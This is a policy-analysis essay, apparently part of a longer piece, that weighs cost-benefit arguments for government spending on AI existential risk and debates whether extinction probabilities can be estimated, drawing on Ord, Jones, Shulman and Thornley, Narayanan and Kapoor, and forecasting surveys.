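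### The break-even probability

A little algebra makes this more exact. Suppose a disaster has probability p in any year and would cause a loss L. The expected loss is then p × L a year. A protective measure that costs C a year and removes a fraction f of the risk saves f × p × L on average, so it is worth having when f × p × L is greater than C. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

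p* = C / (f × L)

If the true probability is above p*, the measure is worth its cost.

For the United States, an estimate of L can start from the value that government agencies put on preventing a death, about $10 million. They base this figure largely on the extra pay workers want for risky jobs. If each of 10,000 people would give up $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The country has about 340 million people, so the loss of all of them comes to $3.4 quadrillion.

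| Yearly cost of the measure | Share of the risk it removes | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.003% (1 in 34,000) |
| $1 billion | 0.01% | 0.3% (1 in 340) |
| $1 trillion | 50% | 0.06% (1 in 1,700) |
| $1 trillion | 1% | 3% (1 in 34) |

A $1 billion programme that removes 1 percent of the danger is therefore worth its cost even if the chance of extinction is only 0.003 percent a year. A trillion-dollar programme, which would cost about as much as the US military, is worth it if it removes half the danger and the chance of extinction is at least about 0.06 percent a year. Both thresholds are low, and many self-described sceptics would probably put the risk above at least the lower one.

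Nobody knows f for AI. Engineers can estimate f for seat belts by comparing deaths with and without them, but there has never been an AI catastrophe, so this method doesn't work for AI safety measures. A plausible guess for a given safety programme might be 1 percent or 0.01 percent, and the second row of the table shows how such a change affects the answer. Some measures might even have a negative f. For example, if a ban in one country moved the research to a less careful one, the danger would grow, and no probability of disaster would justify the ban.

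This also explains why people with similar fears can want opposite things. Coxon and Amodei disagree about how much a cautious company improves safety by staying in the AI race.

The other two terms are also less simple than they look. C has to include whatever people give up, so for a measure that slows AI down, it includes the lost benefits of AI as well as inspectors' salaries. L leaves out everyone outside the United States, all future generations, and any disaster in which people survive but permanently lose control, because nobody has a price for that. On the other hand, the $10 million figure comes from people's choices about small risks, and it gives a strange result when applied to a whole nation. The total of $3.4 quadrillion is about 110 times the country's yearly GDP, which is more than it could pay.

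### The same sum for asteroids

The probabilities most often used in such calculations come from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) estimates existential risks over the next hundred years. Ord put the risk from asteroids at 1 in a million, from nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and from "unaligned" AI, roughly AI whose goals conflict with ours, at 1 in 10. In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he reported that none of the figures he reviewed had changed much. He thought nuclear risk had risen and climate risk had fallen, with no clear direction for AI.

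Ord says these are his best guesses at the right order of magnitude, and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an admiring review from 2020, finds that margin surprisingly narrow. The review points out that the asteroid figure is based on real evidence and an established model. The AI figure cannot be much too low, because 1 in 10 is already near the top of the scale, but it could be several orders of magnitude too high.

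Ord's asteroid estimate amounts to 1 in 100 million a year. Multiplied by $3.4 quadrillion, that is an expected loss of $34 million a year. NASA asked for $304.2 million for planetary defence in 2026, about nine times as much, so the programme would fail the test on extinction risk alone, even if it removed all of that risk. It may still be worth the money, because most of the asteroids NASA is looking for could destroy a region but not humanity, they hit far more often than those that could cause extinction, and people in every country benefit from the search.

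For AI, a risk of 1 in 10 per century is about 0.1 percent a year, and the expected loss is about $3.4 trillion a year. That is well above the break-even points for the $1 billion programme that removes 1 percent of the risk and the $1 trillion programme that removes half. It is also 100,000 times the figure for asteroids. If the United States took "in proportion" literally and multiplied its asteroid budget by 100,000, it would spend about $30 trillion a year on AI safety, which is nearly its entire GDP. So the first premise should be read more carefully, to mean that governments should put each extra dollar where it removes the most expected loss, which again depends on f as much as on the probability.

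Premise 2 also supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. If Ord's figure for AI were a thousand times too high, AI would still be a hundred times as likely as an asteroid to end humanity, so the premise would be true. But the expected loss would be $3.4 billion a year, and a $1 billion programme would then have to remove almost 30 percent of the danger to pay for itself. Showing that AI is more dangerous than asteroids is fairly easy, but it justifies only a programme of roughly the size and kind that asteroids have, and nuclear-style controls would need a much stronger argument.

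### Jones on how much to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic. Jones, a Stanford economist, notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in reduced economic activity in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent. He does not think 4 percent was necessarily the right amount. But he argues that if Americans will give up that much to avoid a 0.3 percent risk, avoiding a 1 percent risk of everyone dying ought to be worth a great deal to them. At $10 million a life, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person.

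To get from there to a budget, Jones imagines a typical person who decides how much income to give up each year for a decade. At the end of the decade AI either kills everyone or doesn't. His baseline assumptions are:

- The chance of extinction is 1 percent if nobody spends anything.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending the equivalent of one whole year's GDP removes half of the removable part.
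- Each life is worth $10 million, or about 180 times average yearly consumption.
- Future generations count for nothing.

If S is total spending in years of GDP, the remaining risk is 1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^S). Spending one year's GDP cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, spending a second year's cuts it to about 0.63 percent, and no amount of spending cuts it below 0.5 percent.

On these assumptions, Jones calculates that it is best to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. Halving the initial risk lowers the best amount to 8.3 percent of GDP, and valuing a future population the size of today's raises it to 29.5 percent. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with varying inputs, in which the initial risk, for example, was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2 percent. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in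 about 65 percent of the runs, but zero in a third of them, because the danger was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

The headline figures deserve some suspicion because they don't fit Jones's own valuation of the risk. He values removing the entire 1 percent risk at about 1.2 years of GDP. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs almost 1.6 years of GDP but removes only a third of the risk, a benefit worth about 0.4 years. The mismatch seems to come from the units. The March 2025 version of the model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but values lives in single years' income, which makes the spending look ten times too cheap. If both are measured in single years' income, the best level of spending in the baseline case falls to zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the risk over the decade is above roughly 2.4 percent. Some people do put it that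 high. In a survey Jones cites, the median AI researcher estimated the existential risk at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, though the survey was not about a single decade.

A simpler calculation avoids the problem. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year for a decade costs a tenth of a year's GDP. If eliminating a 1 percent risk is worth 1.2 years' GDP, the spending pays for itself by removing about 8 percent of the risk. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that the right amount is at least 1 percent of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, and "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He may well be right, but the case depends on whether $310 billion a year would remove 8 percent of the risk, and he acknowledges that nobody knows how effective such spending would be.

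Jones asks in this paper how much to spend on safety if AI goes ahead; he does not advocate stopping it. In an earlier paper, he asked what risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth, and found that if AI also helps people live longer, fairly large risks can be worth taking. The $10 million figure on the cost side of the formula makes both extinction and a delayed cure expensive.

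### Shulman and Thornley on present lives

Much of the philosophical writing on existential risk relies on longtermism, which in its strong form holds that the loss of all future generations would be overwhelmingly worse than the deaths of everyone alive. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that this is the wrong case to put to a government. Many voters do not share the premise, and it implies policies that no democracy would keep for long, such as cutting pensions and parks to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Although Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, they propose that its supporters ask governments only for what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports.

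They begin with Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics and his 5 percent chance of a full-scale nuclear war, which is much higher than his figure for a nuclear war that humanity never recovers from. Together, these give at least a 17 percent chance over a century, or about 1.85 percent per decade, of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. Since that is at least five in nine of the world's people, an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

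They then propose a package of measures. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that tests waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, steps to reduce nuclear risk, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is multiplication:

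- A cut of 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- The benefit might arrive only at the end of the decade, and discounting it at 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The package passes the cost-benefit test, and about 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose most of these inputs to weaken their case. With the values they think more realistic, including a 0.5-point cut in risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

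The weak input is the 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. The paper defends it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, differing only in the things we are unsure about, and suggesting that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. The paper calls that a low bar, and it does sound modest.

Their calculation is a narrower argument about AI than it looks. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package, and most of the rest is for pandemics. By their account, the pandemic measures would be worth the money even if they only prevented outbreaks like Covid-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. The AI spending has to be justified separately. On their figures, spending $10 billion on AI over the decade pays for itself if it has about a 1 in 65,000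 chance of preventing a global catastrophe. Since global spending on the problem was below $100 million a year by their estimate, it is easy to believe that the first few billion dollars would reduce the risk by at least that much. The calculation does not support a trillion-dollar programme or a ban in the same way.

Counting only American lives also understates the case for countries acting together. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It would be too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could share the cost and each gain more than it paid.

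### Pascal's mugging

If any danger becomes worth fighting once the possible loss is large enough, people can justify almost anything by describing a large enough loss. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it in 2007. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) tells it as a story in which a mugger who has forgotten to bring a weapon stops the mathematician Blaise Pascal. The mugger claims to have magical powers and offers to give Pascal extra days of happy life tomorrow in return for his wallet. Pascal thinks the chance that this is true is 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger therefore promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which makes the expected gain about 100 days for a wallet worth one day. Pascal can find no mistake in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

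*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, by the philosopher Dylan Balfour, presents a version of Pascal's mugging without magic. The mugger asks for a pint in a pub, and the argument relies on how long humanity might plausibly last and the tiny chance that an everyday act could affect this.

The writer Cory Doctorow makes a related complaint in Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, written after he shared a stage with Bengio in Montreal in 2026. Bengio had insisted that because superhuman AI might do terrible things, it was irresponsible not to take precautions. To Doctorow this sounded like Pascal's wager, in which a sensible person believes in God because believing takes little and the possible reward is infinite. He asks how anyone would know that they had lost the bet. His examples are about the trillions of dollars that companies are spending to build such an AI. Bengio's precautions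 would not require that spending, so the question only partly applies to them. It does apply in one way, because if twenty years pass without a catastrophe, supporters of precaution can say that the precautions worked, and that will be hard to disprove.

Price accepts that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable worry in general, and says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people giving the warning, which a stranger in an alley doesn't have. His main reply is that the worry does not apply to AI, because experts give probabilities that are far from tiny. Others add that people sensibly act on quite small probabilities all the time. *Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that we routinely insure against or try to prevent risks of one in a million. That is about the chance of dying on a 500-mile drive, and people don't generally consider it fanatical to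 wear a seat belt.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis has another defence against Pascal's mugging, because it caps the loss. Bostrom's mugger wins by raising the promised reward until it outweighs any doubt. In the break-even formula, the loss L stays at $3.4 quadrillion whatever anyone promises or threatens, so an annual probability of one in a billion justifies spending at most $3.4 million. The mugging is a much bigger problem for people who count trillions of future lives, which is another reason to leave those lives out.

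Price's reply still has a gap, and Thornley, who favours more work on AI safety, is one of the people who noticed it. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell. A stranger offers to fix the toss in return for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50 percent, but you should obviously keep your wallet, because the chance that the stranger can change the result is almost nil. Your decision should depend on the probability that your action makes a difference. In the formula, this is p × f, so a high p is not enough.

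Thornley thinks work on AI safety passes this test, because a small number of companies and politicians will make the main decisions and other people can influence them. Governments should pass it more easily than individuals. If the risk is 0.1 percent a year and a $1 billion programme removes 1 percent of that risk, the programme has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of preventing the end of humanity. That is ten times the risk on the 500-mile drive, and well within the range where governments already make safety rules.

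All these replies assume that the probability of an AI catastrophe is at least close to 1 percent. David Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of longtermism, objects to treating such a figure as the default. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad (2025) describes a habit of answering criticism by saying that even a 1 percent chance would be enough, without giving new evidence that the chance is that high. He gives the example of a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever, to which he would assign a probability below 1 in 10^100. People can invent countless such disasters, and they cannot all happen, so most must have minute probabilities, and anyone who assigns 1 percent to one of them needs evidence for it.

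Richard Yetter-Chappell, whose writing Thorstad had used as an example, replied that he had only been explaining how expected value works. He added that he does not find the carols remotely as credible as the hypothesis he had been defending, that the danger to humanity is unusually high now but will later fall and stay low. The two points are compatible. A 1 percent chance of extinction would justify a good deal of spending, but it takes evidence, and not just an expected value calculation, to establish whether AI poses anything like that chance.

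## Whether the probability of an AI catastrophe can be estimated

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so the evidence Thorstad asks for cannot come from past cases. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that anyone has found it elsewhere. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that the published estimates are guesses and that governments should not act on them.

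They don't object to academic forecasts of extinction, or to companies using such forecasts privately. But they think governments are different, because a state that limits people's freedom owes those people a reason they could accept. If a government stopped developers from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify, businesses that depend on those models would be harmed, and they could fairly ask where the probability behind the rule came from.

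A forecaster could justify an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe with past cases, a tested model of how the world works, or personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each of these fails for AI.

### Past cases

Most estimates of risk start from a reference class, the set of past events from which people estimate the probability of a new one. A car insurer looks at accidents among drivers in the same city, then perhaps narrows the set to drivers of the same age. Choosing the class always involves some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20 percent, which is good enough for an insurer.

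Probabilities are harder to estimate for political events. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, so a Greek exit had no exact precedent. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, pointed out that it still belonged to broader classes, such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this reasoning for politics, but they think extinction by AI is much further from anything that has happened. Writers have compared it with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these comparisons shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

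*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses reference classes to estimate the probability of human extinction by 2070. The estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which comparisons one uses and how one combines them. If superhuman AI is like the arrival of humans among the other large animals, the outlook is bad, because 67 percent of species died out in the worst case in that class. If it is like other alleged threats to humanity, such as supernovas and bioterrorism, the highest figure is 0.056 percent.

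Even within one class, the estimate depends on how people count. One of Freitas-Groff's classes treats AI as the latest in a series of inventions that looked dangerous. Under a standard statistical rule, after n such inventions and no extinction, the chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5 / (n + 1). If history contains 81 threatening inventions, that chance is 0.6 percent, but it rises to about 6 percent if the same inventions are grouped into seven categories.

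Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough but concludes that it gives a non-speculative reason for concern. The exercise also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's position, since a government can't use a range that wide to decide how much to spend.

### Why asteroids are the exception

A good enough model can produce a probability without any past cases. In an Arthur Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a thief at exactly two thirds. The thief is hunting for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and Holmes has worked out everything about the plan except which bust it is. Real risks can rarely be modeled this completely, but Narayanan and Kapoor grant that asteroid impacts nearly can, because astronomers can combine observations with physics.

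The method starts with small asteroids, which hit the atmosphere all the time. Satellites and other instruments record the explosions and measure their energy, and astronomers then look for a relationship between energy and frequency. One well-known fit to satellite data gives the number of impacts per year with an energy of at least E kilotons of TNT as

N = 3.7 × E^(−0.9)

An impact of 5 kilotons or more therefore happens about once a year, and each tenfold increase in energy makes impacts about eight times rarer. The formula gives roughly one 10-megaton impact every thousand years, about the size of the explosion that flattened a Siberian forest in 1908. An impact of 100,000 megatons, which no human has seen, would take an asteroid slightly more than a kilometre wide, and the formula gives one every 4 million years.

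Researchers can calculate how large an asteroid impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. They use data from nuclear tests, and a few assumptions, to work out how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world.

Astronomers can also check the result by counting craters on the Moon and, with telescopes, the asteroids themselves. Those counts suggest that kilometre-sized asteroids hit Earth about once every 500,000 years, several times more often than the simple formula implies. So asteroid estimates have errors too, but astronomers agree on how to reduce them, and a small impact is the same kind of event as a large one.

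There is no agreed method for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, as there is for asteroid impacts. Some researchers have estimated when human-level AI might arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, and by guessing how much that is. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions much weaker than the ones astronomers make. The estimates also cover only when powerful AI might arrive, not whether people would lose control of it.

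A reader commenting on their essay also points out that astronomers can calculate how often asteroids would hit Earth if nobody did anything, and then ask how much a deflection mission would help. AI risk has no such baseline, because people create the hazard and companies try to make their products controllable anyway. A forecast of an AI catastrophe therefore includes a guess about what companies and governments will do.

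Estimates from people in the industry show how much confusion this can cause. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several in a footnote. Besides Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent within a decade, it cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down. Averaging these estimates would be meaningless because they differ in time frame and conditions.

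### Two forecasters and their track records

That leaves subjective probability, which rests on a forecaster's judgement rather than on data or a tested model. Forecasters who can't explain a number can still ask people to trust it because they have been right before. This works reasonably well for elections and wars. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't work for extinction, partly because skill at predicting elections may not carry over, and partly for a mathematical reason.

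They imagine two forecasters, F and G, and a large supply of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F is perfect and always gives the true probability. G is nearly perfect but never goes below 1 percent. If the true chance of something is one in a million, F says one in a million and G says 1 percent, which is ten thousand times too high. F is plainly the better guide to rare disasters, but G's mistake hardly affects the usual scores:

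- The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the true chance is 0.5 percent and the event doesn't happen, F's penalty is 0.000025 and G's is 0.0001.
- The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. In the same case F scores −0.005 and G scores −0.010.

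F and G differ only on events with a true probability below 1 percent, which make up 1 percent of all events. Averaged over all events, F's expected advantage is about 0.000025 under the logarithmic score and 0.0000003 under the Brier score, far smaller than the variation due to luck. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure of beating G under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare events.

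The arithmetic is right, but those huge numbers depend on having F and G forecast different events, so one may get luckier questions than the other. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, because they give identical answers to everything above 1 percent. Asking only about rare events helps even more.

| What F and G forecast | Forecasts needed, logarithmic score | Forecasts needed, Brier score |
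|---|---|---|
| Different events, of every probability | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| The same events, of every probability | about 100,000 | about 80,000 |
| The same events, all with true probabilities below 1% | about 1,000 | about 800 |

Large errors are even easier to catch. If 300 unrelated events each had a 1 percent chance of happening, there would be only a 5 percent chance that none of them did. If a forecaster gave 1 percent to 300 events that were really one-in-a-million, almost certainly none would happen, and the forecaster would soon look wrong.

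A test of forecasters' judgement about rare events is possible in principle, but it would have to use hundreds of them, such as dam failures and airline crashes. Even then, someone with excellent judgement about dams may have none about superintelligence. The serious obstacle is the lack of cases similar to an AI catastrophe, which a better scoring method would not remove.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

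The best-known attempt to collect careful judgements is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for which the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, recruited 169 people. It ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* divides the participants into experts on the various dangers and superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions.

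Over several months the participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The organisers paid those who did well, but since nobody can collect a prize after an extinction, they based the payments partly on how well people predicted other forecasters' answers. Researchers had tried this method on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, where it was as accurate as ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it helps with AI, because people with little evidence can do well by guessing what the crowd thinks. Once the organisers had published the medians, later forecasters could also start from those.

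The participants gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quarter at or below | Median | Upper quarter at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The median expert thought extinction by AI about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. For extinction from any cause, the experts' figure was 6 percent and the superforecasters' was 1 percent, Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The tournament had a separate category for catastrophes, defined as the death of at least a tenth of the world's people within five years.

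Months of argument changed few minds. A follow-up study of people with opposing views traced many of their disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' reasons and found speculation rather than the models they had hoped for. Some forecasters imagined an AI accidentally wiping out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. Others thought an AI might look for resources in space and leave people alone. These stories are no worse than other people's stories about superintelligence, but they do not appear to reflect special knowledge.

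### What AI researchers believe

Surveys reach many more people than a tournament, but each person spends much less time on the question. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 who had published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 were asked one version of the extinction question, which also covered permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some researchers gave very large probabilities. Grace and colleagues report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

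Grace's team repeated the survey in 2024 and published the results in 2026. Of 1,580 researchers, more than half put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 percent or higher, and 72 percent wanted safety research to be given higher priority, as Alexander reports. Concern may have risen a little since 2023, when that first share had already reached 51 percent on one wording of the question.

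Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers should ignore these surveys. They argue that people who think AI will change the world are more likely both to become AI researchers and to think AI could end the world. In the smaller AI safety community, a high estimate can become a way to show commitment. Forecasters, too, often come from circles that already worry about extinction, and averaging many answers doesn't remove a bias that all the respondents share.

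They also say that worried researchers may have been more willing to respond. Katja Grace and colleagues checked for this and found that most groups responded at similar rates. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because we don't know how worried the researchers who ignored the survey were. Grace, who has led four rounds of the survey since 2016, defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and thinks misunderstandings have led people to underrate it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey for how it framed the extinction question.

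Self-selection can have a large effect on survey results. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked attendees a similar question beforehand, and the mean answer was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' figure. The people who chose to come were probably unusual, but the organisers had also changed the wording slightly, and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys.

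Agreement can also be worthless as evidence if everyone relies on the same source. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the survey question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Their answers clustered around 10%, while human answers vary widely. The models probably learned the number from published estimates, so their agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence.

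The surveys show that concern about extinction is common among people who know the technology well, but they are poor evidence for any particular probability. Using the mean estimate of 16 percent instead of the median of 5 percent would triple the expected loss.

### Forecasts of AI progress

By 2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, so the organisers could check some of the short-term forecasts. AI had done better than most participants expected on three standard tests of language models and on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given these results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, a result to which superforecasters had given a probability of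 2.3 percent and experts 8.6 percent.

The participants underestimated some technologies but overestimated machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. The median superforecaster expected them to remove 0.32 million tonnes in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.6 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue, although the median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate.

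Some of this evidence counts against Narayanan and Kapoor. They had written that anyone who gives weight to the extinction forecasts should trust the superforecasters more than the AI experts, because training in forecasting usually helps more than knowledge of the subject. But the superforecasters predicted AI progress less accurately than the experts did. Narayanan and Kapoor had also doubted that combining forecasts would make them more accurate, though it did for short-term questions.

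On extinction, the forecasting record supports those who doubt that the probability can be estimated. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on short-term questions about 2024 and their beliefs about long-term risks by 2100.

The extinction forecast combines the chances that AI becomes extremely capable, that people lose control of it, and that the loss of control ends in extinction. The Olympiad result is mainly evidence about capability. One forecaster may have arrived at 0.38 percent by giving very powerful AI a 20 percent chance of arriving this century. If that chance rises to 80 percent and nothing else changes, the extinction forecast rises to about 1.5 percent. Another forecaster may have arrived at the same figure by assuming that powerful AI was nearly certain and would almost always be safe. That forecaster would have no reason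 to change it.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an April and May 2026 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

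Experts and superforecasters had both raised their expectations of AI's importance since the previous summer, superforecasters by more. Both groups may still have been too cautious. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80 percent success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had measured 3.1 hours for a model from Anthropic.

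Despite faster progress, about 58 percent of experts and 70 percent of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in the next round of the survey, in May and June, experts and superforecasters also thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050. A person can consistently expect a technology to be very useful and to cause a disaster at some point, without expecting it to cause extinction.

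Capability forecasts still matter a good deal to the policy dispute, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged. In 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance of machine intelligence equal to humans' by 2040. They accepted the number but objected that the definition required only success in graduate exams. They wrote that they would have supported making a safe transition to AGI a global priority if they had believed real parity was that likely. The 2026 panel used a much more demanding definition, and its experts' median answers imply roughly a one in five chance by 2039. That is far below 96 percent, but high enough to make whether to prioritize a safe transition a practical question.

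### Acting without a reliable number

People who want governments to act reply that doing nothing also depends on a probability. A government that refuses to pay for a precaution behaves as if the risk were below the break-even point, whether or not any official writes the number down. Critics rely on probabilities too. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor joked that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which puts their own limit for optimism at around 0.015 percent.

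Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. They therefore discuss at length why forecasters might overestimate the danger, but not why forecasters might underestimate it. This seems fair for a ban, but it is less persuasive for research or monitoring, which restrict nobody. A government considering those measures needs to know about errors in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible. One reader reasonably asked whether policies should also do good if the risk is high.

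Another reply is that governments routinely rely on imprecise expert judgement. Before the Challenger accident, NASA's engineers judged the shuttle's risk about right without a long record of flights. Nuclear regulators also lacked a long record. In 1975 a study for the US government put the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Reviewers soon found that the study had badly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and in 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted. Regulators kept the method and improved it because they still had to decide which reactors were safe enough to run.

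These comparisons are of limited use because the engineers knew the rocket's parts, and the reactor study built up its estimate from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Human extinction can't be broken down into known parts in the same way. Structured expert judgement about AI works better for nearer and smaller dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changes. The examples of such an outcome included financial losses above $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause, so the results may help governments rank risks but don't show how likely extinction is.

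The strongest reply is that policymakers who are unsure of the risk should calculate expected losses using a weighted average of the probabilities they consider possible. Suppose an official is 90 percent confident that the risk is one in a million, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the pessimists are right and it is one in ten. The weighted average is slightly more than 1 percent, and almost all of it comes from the view the official thinks is probably wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that scoring rules push unsure forecasters towards the high end of their range. Their footnote explains more exactly that the rules reward forecasters for reporting the average, which is the figure policymakers need.

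Uncertainty can therefore raise the estimate a great deal. It does not establish a figure of 1 percent, because that result depends on giving the pessimists a 10 percent chance of being right, which needs a defence. Thorstad's example of endless Christmas carols would not justify a 10 percent chance. The case for AI is stronger because many researchers take the danger seriously and the technology has improved quickly, but the number chosen is still a judgement.

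Time alone will not settle how likely an AI catastrophe is. A pessimist who puts the risk at 0.1 percent a year gives any one year a 99.9 percent chance of passing safely, and a sceptic gives it nearly the same chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore shift the odds between their estimates by only about 1 percent. To learn more, they would have to find events before a catastrophe on which their predictions differ.

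Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can justify a probability of extinction by AI in the way astronomers can for asteroids, and that putting 10 percent into a formula gives a false impression of precision. But some decisions don't need a precise number. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent by 2100 is about 0.005 percent a year if spread evenly, and the AI experts' 3 percent is about 0.04 percent. Both are above the 0.003 percent at which a $1 billion programme that removes 1 percent of the risk breaks even, but below the 0.06 percent needed to justify a trillion-dollar programme that removes half of it. The forecasts of the most worried quarter of the experts, at 0.15 percent a year or more, would justify the trillion-dollar programme, while those of the least worried quarter of the superforecasters might not justify even the $1 billion one. Anyone who wants the trillion-dollar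 programme therefore needs evidence beyond these forecasts that the most worried experts are right.

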